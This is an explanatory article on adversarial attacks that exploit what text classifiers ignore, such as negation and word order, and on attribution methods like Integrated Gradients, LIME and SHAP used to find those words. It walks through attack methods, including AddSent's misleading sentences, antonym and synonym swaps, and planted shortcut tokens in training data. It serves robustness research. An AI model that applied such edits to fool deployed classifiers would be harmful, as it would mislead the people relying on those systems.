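# Adversarial text built from what a classifier ignores: word order, negation and position

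## When does ignoring part of a text make a classifier attackable?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative. A natural language inference model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train most classifiers on examples that people have labelled, then evaluate them on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. A classifier can score well on that test set while ignoring things that determine a text's meaning, such as word order or a "not".

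An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a model err. A survey by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, distinguishes poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, from evasion, where the attacker alters only the input to a fixed model. Attacks on ignored words are evasion attacks. The survey also sorts attackers by access. White-box attackers can read the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Companies rarely publish their models' parameters, so outsiders usually have black-box access, while developers testing their own models have white-box access.

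### Two opposite failures

Write x for the original text and x' for the edited one. Let f(x) be the label the model predicts and y(x) the true label, meaning the one a competent reader would give. Suppose the model starts out right, so that f(x) = y(x). An edit can then expose either of two faults:

- Oversensitivity: f(x') ≠ f(x) while y(x') = y(x).
- Insensitivity: f(x') = f(x) while y(x') ≠ y(x).

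Either way the model ends up wrong about x'. Here is how both would look on one very short film review, with invented predictions:

| Text | True label | Prediction | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending is good, not bad. | positive | positive | none |
| The finale is good, not bad. | positive | negative | oversensitivity |
| The ending is bad, not good. | negative | positive | insensitivity |

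Spelling attacks, which change a few letters that readers see through, exploit oversensitivity. The opposite fault is insensitivity, and the literature has several other names for roughly the same thing. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) calls it undersensitivity, and other papers use "overstability" or "excessive invariance". *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls examples that exploit oversensitivity "fickle" and those that exploit insensitivity "obstinate".

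The requirement that the model classify x correctly before the edit matters when there are only two labels. If the model gets x wrong and keeps its prediction after an edit that changes the correct label, it is then right by luck.

The edit also has to be small. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that without a limit the attack is trivial, because the attacker could replace a positive review with any negative review that the model already misclassifies as positive. That would be an ordinary test error. When the edit is small, the error can be traced to a particular change.

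Even so, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same edited text x' can count as either failure, depending on which text the attacker started from. For example, suppose a model wrongly calls "The ending is bad, not good" positive. If the attacker started from "The ending is good, not bad", the model has failed to respond to a reversal in meaning. If the attacker started from "The ending is awful, not good", which the model correctly calls negative, it has overreacted to a synonym.

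Stable predictions are therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. A follow-up by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), uses the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label. No edit can change its prediction, so it is safe from oversensitivity attacks, but it will be wrong after any edit that changes the correct label of an input it had classified correctly.

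A classifier should ignore many features of a text, such as typing errors, the name of the cinema, and whether the reviewer writes "film" or "movie". Ignoring a feature becomes a weakness when the feature can decide the true label and an attacker can change it without changing what the model does use. The weakness may never show on a test set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) trace this to systematic gaps in the data. They note that in one widely used inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. The training and test sets share this gap, so a crude rule about those words gets answers right on both.

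Film reviews show how much a test score can hide. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to revise reviews so that the sentiment flipped, the text stayed coherent and nothing else changed without need. In one case a worker turned the "worst" scene in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. The researchers then trained several classifiers on 1,707 unrevised reviews:

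| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a linear model over word counts | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text | 87.4% | 82.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%. With two labels, a classifier that is right on an original and wrong on its revision must have given both the same label, so it was insensitive to the edit. The fall in accuracy is the minimum share of pairs where this happened, which is 29% for the linear model and 5% for BERT. The workers were not trying to fool any model, so an attacker who tries several edits and keeps the ones that work should succeed more often.

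### Who judges the edited text?

In an oversensitivity attack, the attacker usually copies the true label from the original text. The edit is a synonym or a misspelling, so the meaning presumably survives, and a program only has to check whether the prediction changed. Sometimes the meaning changes too. Chen and colleagues give the example of replacing "race" with the listed synonym "competition" in "the whole race of human kind". They add that most such edits kept their label in earlier human evaluations.

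An insensitivity attack is meant to change the text so that the label copied from the original no longer applies. No dataset contains the new label, so a person has to read x' and decide what it should be.

Gardner and colleagues doubt that a program could do the reading for the harder edits, since rules that reliably change a text's label mostly require a model that can already do the task. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance measure that always places texts with the same true label closer together than texts with different labels. They show formally that building one is as hard as solving the task, because it would allow perfect classification of any new text by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Since even deleting a single "not" can reverse what a text means, the size of an edit cannot replace a judgment about the text's label.

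Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, with a fixed limit on how much each image could change, and counted a success only if more than 70% of a group of human labellers agreed on a new digit. At the larger of two comparable limits, an automated method succeeded on 37% of images and people working by hand succeeded on 88%. At the smaller limit, the figures were 21% and 26%, so working by hand had a larger advantage when more change was allowed.

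Those are images, where pixel distance at least means something. For text, researchers often fall back on edits that probably change the label. Chen and colleagues replace one word with its antonym, and concede that this can leave the label unchanged. In their example, a speaker calls the weather great and proposes an outing. If "great" becomes "bad", the proposal still implies that the speaker wants some outdoor activity. They reduce such failures by leaving out sentence pairs labelled neutral, where an antonym may well not change the label. Kaushik and colleagues instead inspected each revised review themselves over four weeks and rejected about 2%.

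Shuffling the words of "The ending is good, not bad" can have at least three results. "Not bad, the ending is good" keeps the original label, "The ending is bad, not good" reverses it, and "Not the is bad ending good" has no label that a reader could defend. A classifier that only counts words must assign all three the same label as the original. That label is right for the first, wrong for the second, and neither for the third. So whether an unchanged prediction is an error depends on which sentences the shuffling produced.

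Researchers have made opposite assumptions about whether a model should respond to changes in word order. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, swap neighbouring words, with at most one swap for every four words, and assume that this should not change a dialogue system's reply. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, reorder text drastically and argue that a reliable model should be sensitive to such changes. It seems reasonable to hold both positions, because the first edit changes word order much less than the second.

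Gupta and colleagues, though, study the third outcome. They apply edits that erase a text's meaning and find that models of the BERT family still return confident labels, which agree closely with the labels for the original texts. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) uses the term "rubbish examples" for inputs that a person would assign to no class but a model labels with high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues put such inputs in a separate "garbage class" and exclude them from the definition of an insensitivity attack. The exclusion seems right. A sentiment classifier with two outputs must give gibberish one of its two labels, so the most it can do is lower its confidence. Failing to do so is a fault, but a different one from labeling a bad review as good.

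### Where the idea came from

The attack that put this problem on the map for language was AddSent, from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. The systems in question receive a paragraph and a question and pick out a stretch of the paragraph as the answer. AddSent appends one misleading sentence to the paragraph, in four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
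2. Invent a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Join the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar and three more discard bad sentences, then run the model on each survivor and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

The last step needs only black-box access. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures on four models that Jia and Liang examined, the model took its wrong answer from the added sentence. A variant that adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, lowered the sixteen-model average to about 47. People lost only 3.4 points on that variant, so the added sentences rarely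 misled human readers.

AddSent fits the definitions above awkwardly. Formally, it is an oversensitivity attack, because the added sentence changes the model's prediction but not the right answer. Jia and Liang nevertheless called the weakness "overstability". The term makes sense because the model treats a statement about NBC's foreign distribution as if it answered a question about ABC's domestic distribution, failing to separate two sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Near the end of the paper, they propose a pure overstability attack, which alters the meaning of an input and selects the alterations that leave the output unchanged.

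Niu and Bansal tried something close to that a year later, on systems that generate replies in technical-support chats. They negated the main verb of the user's message, so that "I want some coffee" would become "I don't want some coffee", and compared the system's new reply with the reference reply to the original message. If the system had responded to the negation, the match should have worsened. One system's score on technical verbs went from 5.94 to 6.06 out of 100, which was not a significant change. Scores that low are a crude measure, so the result is suggestive at best.

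Jacobsen and colleagues formally described the same fault in image classifiers in 2018, under the name excessive invariance. They built a network that can run backwards from its internal values to an image. Only some of those values determine the class scores. They combined those values from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but received exactly the scores of the first, across all 1,000 classes. They partly blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but doesn't require it to use every relevant feature, so it can ignore the rest once a few are enough.

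The figures describe systems from 2017 and 2018 and are weak evidence of how any current model would perform, but the definitions still apply and y(x') is just as hard to judge.

### Ignoring one cue and leaning on another

A model can take an edit into account and still make the same prediction. For example, a classifier might add up a score for each word, with +2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", and answer "positive" whenever the total is above zero. It would give "good" a score of 2 and "not good" a score of 1.5, so it would label both positive even though "not" lowered the score. Someone who saw only the labels couldn't tell this classifier from one that gives "not" no weight. This is one reason researchers use attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients, which assign a number to each word's contribution.

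The two faults call for different tests. A tester can find an ignored cue by changing it so that the true label changes too, then checking whether the prediction stays the same. To find a cue that carries too much weight, the tester can change it without changing the true label and see whether the prediction changes. Kaushik and colleagues found cues of the second kind in their linear models, where "romantic" counted towards a positive verdict and "horror" towards a negative one, although neither genre determines whether a film is good. They also trained five classifiers on reviews from which they had deleted the passages that workers had edited to flip the sentiment. On intact reviews, three of the five still scored between 57.8% and 60.2%, a little better than guessing, but BERT scored only 49.2%.

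The same model often ignores changes that matter and reacts to changes that don't. Chen and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained for natural language inference. Swapping in an antonym, which should have changed the prediction, failed to change it 57% of the time, and swapping in synonyms, which should not have changed it, did so 37% of the time. The gap between these rates means little, because the synonym attack could replace any number of words and the antonym attack only one, and because the 57% includes any antonym swaps that didn't change the true label. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) found both faults in question-answering models, where some important nouns had almost no influence on the answer and some filler words had a great deal.

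## How does an attribution show what a classifier ignores, and when does it mislead?

Testers can't try an edit on every word of every review, because a person has to judge the true label of each edited text. Attributions narrow the search because a computer can score every word without a human reading the text. If a word matters to a reader but scores close to zero, the model may be ignoring it, so a tester can start by editing that word. Low scores do correspond to ignored words in simple models, but in models that combine words, a word can score zero and still decide the prediction.

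### Integrated Gradients

Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a number for each one, usually a probability. F(x) is the number for the label under study when the input is the text x. From here on, x' stands for the baseline, the uninformative input that the method compares with x. Earlier, x' stood for an edited text.

As a measure of importance, the gradient of F at x can miss a word that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input: F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. The gradient is also close to zero when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, because a small change to any word then barely changes the probability.

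Integrated Gradients gets round the flat stretch by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the text:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

To compute it, a program does the following:

1. It draws a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the text (α = 1).
2. It computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line and takes the average.
3. It multiplies that average by the distance that input i has travelled, x_i − x'_i.

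A word enters a neural network as an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long, so the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The method uses gradients, so it needs white-box access. Most points on the line between a blank and the actual input don't correspond to any text. For example, there is no word halfway between a blank and "good", so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs that nobody could type.

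The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. If the probability of "positive" is 0.5 for the baseline and 0.9 for the review, the words' scores add up to 0.4. Developers can use this property to check the computation. If the computed scores don't add up to the difference, they need more points on the line.

The choice of baseline affects the attribution scores. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question filled with padding, the symbol programmers add to bring short texts up to the required length. They left the image, table or passage in place so that only the question's words received scores. They also excluded image questions for which the model gave the same answer when the question was empty, because the scores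 are uninformative when the baseline and the input lead to the same prediction.

The choice of baseline also matters because an empty one compares a word with its absence, which may not be the edit a tester has in mind. Suppose a classifier starts every review at +1, adds 0 for "good" and −3 for "bad", and outputs "positive" when the total is above zero. In "good film", "good" gets a score of zero because deleting it doesn't change the total, yet replacing it with "bad" changes the output to "negative". A baseline containing "bad" would reveal this, but to compute F for that baseline the tester has to run the edited text anyway.

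### Scoring words without gradients

Leave-one-out scoring needs only black-box access. The tester deletes one word, runs the model again and records the drop:

score of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

A text of n words takes n + 1 queries. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a closely related method, occlusion, which masks or replaces each token (a word or a piece of a word) and measures the change in the output.

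LIME also hides words, but many at a time. It creates perhaps a thousand copies of the text, each with a random subset of the words masked or dropped, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words were present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients are the words' scores. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that 1,000 copies worked clearly better than 100, and that 3,000 worked hardly better than 1,000.

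SHAP, another popular method, averages the effect of adding each word to the baseline over every order in which the words could be added. The number of orders grows so fast with the length of the text that software has to approximate the average.

### A word-counting model, where the scores are right

In this example, the classifier again adds up a score for each word, now with weights of +2 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and 0 for "film". The total is its logit, the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability. A logit above zero means "positive". The text is "film not good", and the baseline is an empty text with a logit of 0.

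At every point between the baseline and the text, the gradient for each word is its weight. So Integrated Gradients gives each word its weight, which is 2 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and 0 for "film". These add up to 1.9, which is F(x) − F(x'). Leave-one-out gives the same three numbers.

The score for "not" is tiny compared with the score for "good", which suggests inserting "not" as an attack. The model correctly classifies "film good" as positive. Adding "not" lowers the logit from 2 to 1.9, so the prediction stays positive although the true label is now negative. One "not" can change the prediction only if the other words' scores add up to between 0 and 0.1.

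In a model of this kind, a word always contributes the same amount, so its score in one text applies to every other text. This is rarely true of neural networks.

### A negation model, where a zero misleads

The next model does handle negation. Let s be 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 if it doesn't, let n be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and let the logit be F(s, n) = s(1 − 2n). The word "film" again has no effect on the logit.

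| Text | s | n | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| film not | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| film not good | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On "film not good" the model correctly gives a negative logit. To find the scores, move from the baseline (0, 0) to the text (1, 1), so that s and n both equal α along the way:

- For "good", the gradient is 1 − 2n, which is 1 − 2α on this line. It starts at +1, ends at −1 and averages 0. The score is 0.
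- For "not", the gradient is −2s, which is −2α on this line. It averages −1. The score is −1.

The scores add up to −1, as completeness requires. Deleting "good" moves the logit from −1 to 0 and removes the negative verdict, yet a reader would wrongly conclude from the scores that the model ignores the word. "Good" raises the logit in the first half of the line and lowers it in the second half, and the two effects cancel in its score.

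SHAP gives the same scores. "Good" contributes +1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added after "not", so its average is 0. A LIME fit that weighted the four texts equally would also give 0 for "good" and −1 for "not".

Leave-one-out catches this case, with scores of −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", but it can miss words that have the same effect. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough to bring the model's output to 1. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both words zero. If the output is a + b − ab, where a and b mark whether each word is present, Integrated Gradients gives each word ½. A tester who relied on leave-one-out would think the model ignored both words, even though removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

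### What the axioms guarantee

In an informal summary of the properties of Integrated Gradients, Mudrakarta and colleagues write that a variable with no influence on the output gets no attribution, and that influential variables always get some. The negation model is a counterexample to the second claim, since "good" influences the output but gets zero attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues propose a narrower axiom, Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the negation model the text and the baseline differ in two words, so the axiom doesn't apply. It hardly ever applies to a real text with an empty baseline, because the two differ in every word. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any variable the function does not depend on.

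Sensitivity(b) implies that a word with a non-zero score affects the model's output somewhere between the baseline and the text. Finding ignored words requires the reverse inference, from a zero score to no effect, which neither axiom implies. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the informal claim behind their attacks by changing low-scoring words and checking whether the answers stayed the same.

A non-zero score doesn't rule out insensitivity either. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, often complete negated prompts wrongly, as in "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet the negation does affect their logits, usually weakening the preference for the wrong completion. Disabling some of the models' attention modules, the parts that pass information between words, largely restored the right preference.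 In such a case, an attribution method could rightly give "cannot" a sizeable score even though the answer is wrong.

### Order and position get no score of their own

All of these methods return one number per word, with no separate number for the contribution of word order. If a classifier labels "The ending is good, not bad" as positive, the scores may show that "good" and "not" mattered, but they can't show whether it mattered that "not" came before "bad".

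An indirect test of whether a classifier ignores word order is to shuffle the text and compute the scores again. In the word-counting model, every word keeps exactly the same score. If the words also keep their scores in a neural network, the network may be treating the text as an unordered collection. Changed scores are harder to interpret, because scores can change a great deal while the prediction stays the same.

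Testers can also try to give position its own score. Transformers, which include BERT and most current language models, would treat a text as an unordered set of tokens without added information about position. Models such as Llama and Qwen add it by rotating vectors inside every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position, while BERT adds a position embedding to each token's embedding. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients keeps the position embeddings and blanks only the words, position gets a score of zero because it is the same in the baseline and the input. If the baseline blanks both, the word's score includes the contribution of position without showing it separately.

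Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, separate a word's contribution from that of its position. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides each amount, called relevance, among a layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. Where the network adds a position value P to a word value E, their rule divides the relevance in proportion to P and E. If P = 1, E = 3 and the relevance is 8, position gets 2 and the word gets 6. For models that encode position by rotating vectors, they collect a separate amount for position at every layer. They prove that the total does not stay the same if position embeddings are left out.

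They report that their version beat the best earlier method of this type on both fine-tuned classifiers and LLaMA 3, and that the position scores alone sometimes beat standard methods. But their last step adds the positive amounts for word and position into one number per token, so a tester interested in position has to look at the position scores before that step. Sundararajan and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in the underlying method, which can give different scores to two networks that produce identical outputs on every input.

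### Measuring interactions

A direct way to find out whether a model combines two words is to compare the effect of both together with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

For "good" and "not" in the negation model, this comes to −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. In the word-counting model, it is 1.9 − 2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0. A value of zero means that "not" has the same effect with or without "good", so the model can't be reversing the meaning of "good".

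The measure needs four queries per pair, and black-box access is enough if the model returns logits. Using probabilities distorts the result because the conversion from logits is nonlinear. In the word-counting model, the same calculation gives about 0.014 on probabilities instead of 0. Longer texts also need more queries. A 20-word text has 190 pairs, and checking them all takes 211 queries, many of them on ungrammatical fragments.

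A strong interaction between words still doesn't show that the model uses their order. The negation model reverses "good" if "not" appears anywhere in the text, so it would classify "good film, not long" as negative. Only swapping or moving words can show whether their order matters.

### What happens when the low-scoring words go

If low-scoring words are unimportant, removing them should leave a text that still supports the prediction. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* tests this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance, estimated from the gradient, as long as the model keeps its prediction. A search that considered up to five candidate words at each step cut the inputs to an average of 2.27 words for answering questions about a paragraph, 2.30 for answering questions about an image, and 1.50 for natural language inference.

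The remaining words were mostly useless to people. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. Human F1 on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 with full questions to 31.7 with reduced ones, and human accuracy on image questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On most of the tasks, workers choosing between a reduced text and one with words removed at random picked each about half the time.

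The scores may still have been right despite these results. One question asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph named practice grounds for both the Broncos and the Panthers. "Broncos" had the lowest score. After it was deleted, no reader could tell which team the question was about, but the model still gave the right answer with about the same confidence. So the score correctly identified a word the model didn't need. The obvious next edit is to ask about the Panthers, whose practice ground was different, but deleting "Broncos" doesn't show how the model will respond to that.

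A score also depends on which other words are present. In another question, removing the lowest-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. An attacker therefore can't assume that ten words with low scores can all be changed at once. The models in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier, but the problem arises with any model in which words can substitute for one another.

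### Tests with planted shortcuts

It is hard to say whether an attribution is right when nobody knows how the model reached its prediction. Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting a rule in the training data. They added made-up tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in such a way that the tokens alone determined the label of those examples. There were three rules:

- One token decides the label.
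- A token decides the label only if another particular token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by the order in which they appear.

The resulting models scored close to 100% on new texts containing the tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. This shows that the trained models had learned the rule. The researchers then checked what share of the planted tokens came out at the top of each method's ranking. These are their results for short film reviews, with an LSTM and with BERT:

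| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The Integrated Gradients rows use logits. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the method ranked the one decisive token first in only 29% of the BERT examples. Replacing the baseline with BERT's mask token raised this to 71%, and using ten times as many points on the line made little difference. The plain gradient did best on BERT but poorly on the LSTM's ordered pairs, so a method that works on one architecture may not work on another. The figures come from a single run.

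These misses matter to someone looking for ignored words, because a decisive token that falls below the top of the ranking looks less important than it is. Even a perfect result on the ordered pairs shows only that the method found the two tokens, since the ranking would look the same if the model had needed both of them in any order. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't reveal the model's logic or the interactions between its inputs. The size of a gradient is also never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the label.

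### A proof that the scores can't settle the question

The problem with the negation model extends beyond one formula. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

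The theorem states that for any score a feature might get, such as zero, and any way a model might respond to a small change in that feature, a flexible enough class of models contains one with exactly that score and response. The proof keeps the model's behavior near the text fixed and changes it elsewhere between the text and the baseline until the feature gets the chosen score. A feature can therefore get the same score in two models even if, near the text, one ignores it and the other reacts strongly to it.

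In the worst case, a rule that uses only the attribution score to flag sensitive models is therefore no better than a coin toss, because its probability of wrongly flagging an insensitive model is at least as high as its probability of correctly flagging a sensitive one. The proof assumes that inputs are continuous and that the class of models can form piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

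This result describes the worst case, and the problem might be less common in real models. For a very simple family of one-variable models, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets was text, so the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in text.

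Attribution is also limited when features carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Words in a review often overlap this way, as "superb" and "brilliant" do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model instead. Suppose a tester wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output when a feature moves by up to δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. In the setting they analyse, n random queries detect a sensitive feature with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, and there are no false alarms. In one of their examples, covering ten features, this takes about 20,000 queries. Testing text often takes far fewer. A tester who wants to know whether inserting "not" changes the verdict on a particular text can find out with one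 query.

### Scores that move when the prediction doesn't

Attackers can also aim at the explanation itself. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, edited 872 film-review sentences so that a RoBERTa classifier, a close relative of BERT, kept its prediction while the Integrated Gradients scores changed as much as possible. They counted a success when the old and new scores were sufficiently dissimilar:

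| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 39.5% |
| Deletion of low-scoring words | 32.1% |

The attack misspells the word with the highest score, so a large shift in the scores isn't surprising. The model may be relying on other words because it no longer recognises that one. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) object to such tests in general because a change in the scores may reflect a change in how the model reached its answer. The deletion results are more reassuring, since removing only the lowest-scoring word changed the explanation substantially in just 7% of sentences.

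Manna and Sett run the reverse test, using edits that do change the prediction, such as synonyms and misspellings. They expect a good method to give clearly different scores before and after the edit. On film reviews with BERT and synonym edits, the distance between the two rankings was 0.74 for LIME, 0.71 for SHAP and only 0.17 for the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients scored 0.53, or 0.76 in a version multiplied by the input. The plain gradient came last here, although it had done best at finding planted tokens in BERT.

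That contradiction is stronger evidence about the tests than about the gradient. On the scale that Manna and Sett use, two unrelated rankings have a distance of 0.5, so a method that assigned random scores would beat the plain gradient. Manna and Sett present their test only as a necessary condition, so a bad method can pass it. The methods also ranked differently on standard deletion tests, so a developer's choice of method may depend on which test they read about.

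### Evidence from language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers with at most a few hundred million parameters. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to check attributions in generative language models, often by intervening inside the network.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, yet putting the negative reviews' name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name, whatever else the review said.

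The researchers then copied internal values from a run with the planted name into a run with a random name. Copying the values for one early layer and a few attention heads (components that move information between words) reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. Those heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole text. This is stronger evidence about cause than an attribution score, because the researchers changed the values and observed the result.

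*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients matched what happened when researchers turned features up or down. It studied 116 features inside a language model rather than words. The correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the direction of its effect. The scores are better than guessing about importance, but far too weak a guide to rely on for a single feature.

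Newer methods may do better. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests one that traces influence through the text a model generates before its answer. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, it beat the simpler scores it was built on in all 40 comparisons, with an average relative gain of 11%. These gains don't measure how often any one score is right.

### Turning a score into an edit

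Edits can mislead too, if they produce texts unlike anything the model has seen. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score may drop after a deletion simply because the result is unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model was trained on the kind of inputs those interventions produce. Many insensitivity tests easily meet the second condition because they produce ordinary sentences, such as "The film is not good", rather than fragments like "film not".

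It is sensible to treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it by editing the text. The tester looks for a low-scoring word that a reader needs, writes a fluent edit that changes the true label, and runs the model on the edited text. If the prediction stays the same, the model was insensitive to that edit, whatever the score was. If the prediction changes, the hypothesis was wrong for that text, and the tester tries another word or text. It is also worth editing some high-scoring words, as the "cannot fly" prompt shows.

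An example from Atmakuri and colleagues shows why the edit is necessary. Their classifier correctly labeled "I am not unhappy" as positive, but Integrated Gradients gave "not" very little weight. They treat this as a failure of the explanation, since "not" is essential to the meaning, but it could equally be a failure of the classifier. Removing "not" and running the classifier on "I am unhappy" would show which. If the label stayed positive, the classifier would be ignoring "not", and if it changed to negative, the low score would be misleading.

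## How were attributions turned into attacks on question-answering models?

In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to decide which words of a question to edit. To their knowledge, nobody had made such extensive use of attributions to build adversarial examples before. They attacked three models, all from 2017 or 2018:

- The image model receives a photograph and a question and picks one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data, so it is a classifier with 3,000 labels. Its accuracy was 61.1%, when the best model of the time reached 66.7%.
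- The table model, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a short program of four operations, such as "first" or "max", and runs it on a table from Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 33.5%.
- The paragraph model picks out a stretch of a paragraph as the answer. Its F1 score was 84.6, the best at the time.

Models this old are a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems, but researchers have kept using the method, which has four steps:

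1. Attribute: compute a score for every word in a large set of questions.
2. List: note which generic words, such as "there" or "how", get high scores, and which informative words, often nouns, score close to zero.
3. Edit: change a word the model seems to ignore, or insert one it relies on too much.
4. Measure: run the same model on the edited questions, without retraining it, and compare the answers.

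One question asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the image model correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the model still answered "very", which is wrong for bricks. It gave the same answer to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". Since that question has no right answer, the model's reply shows that it answers nonsense questions, not that it missed a change in the right answer.

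### Deleting everything but the top-scoring words

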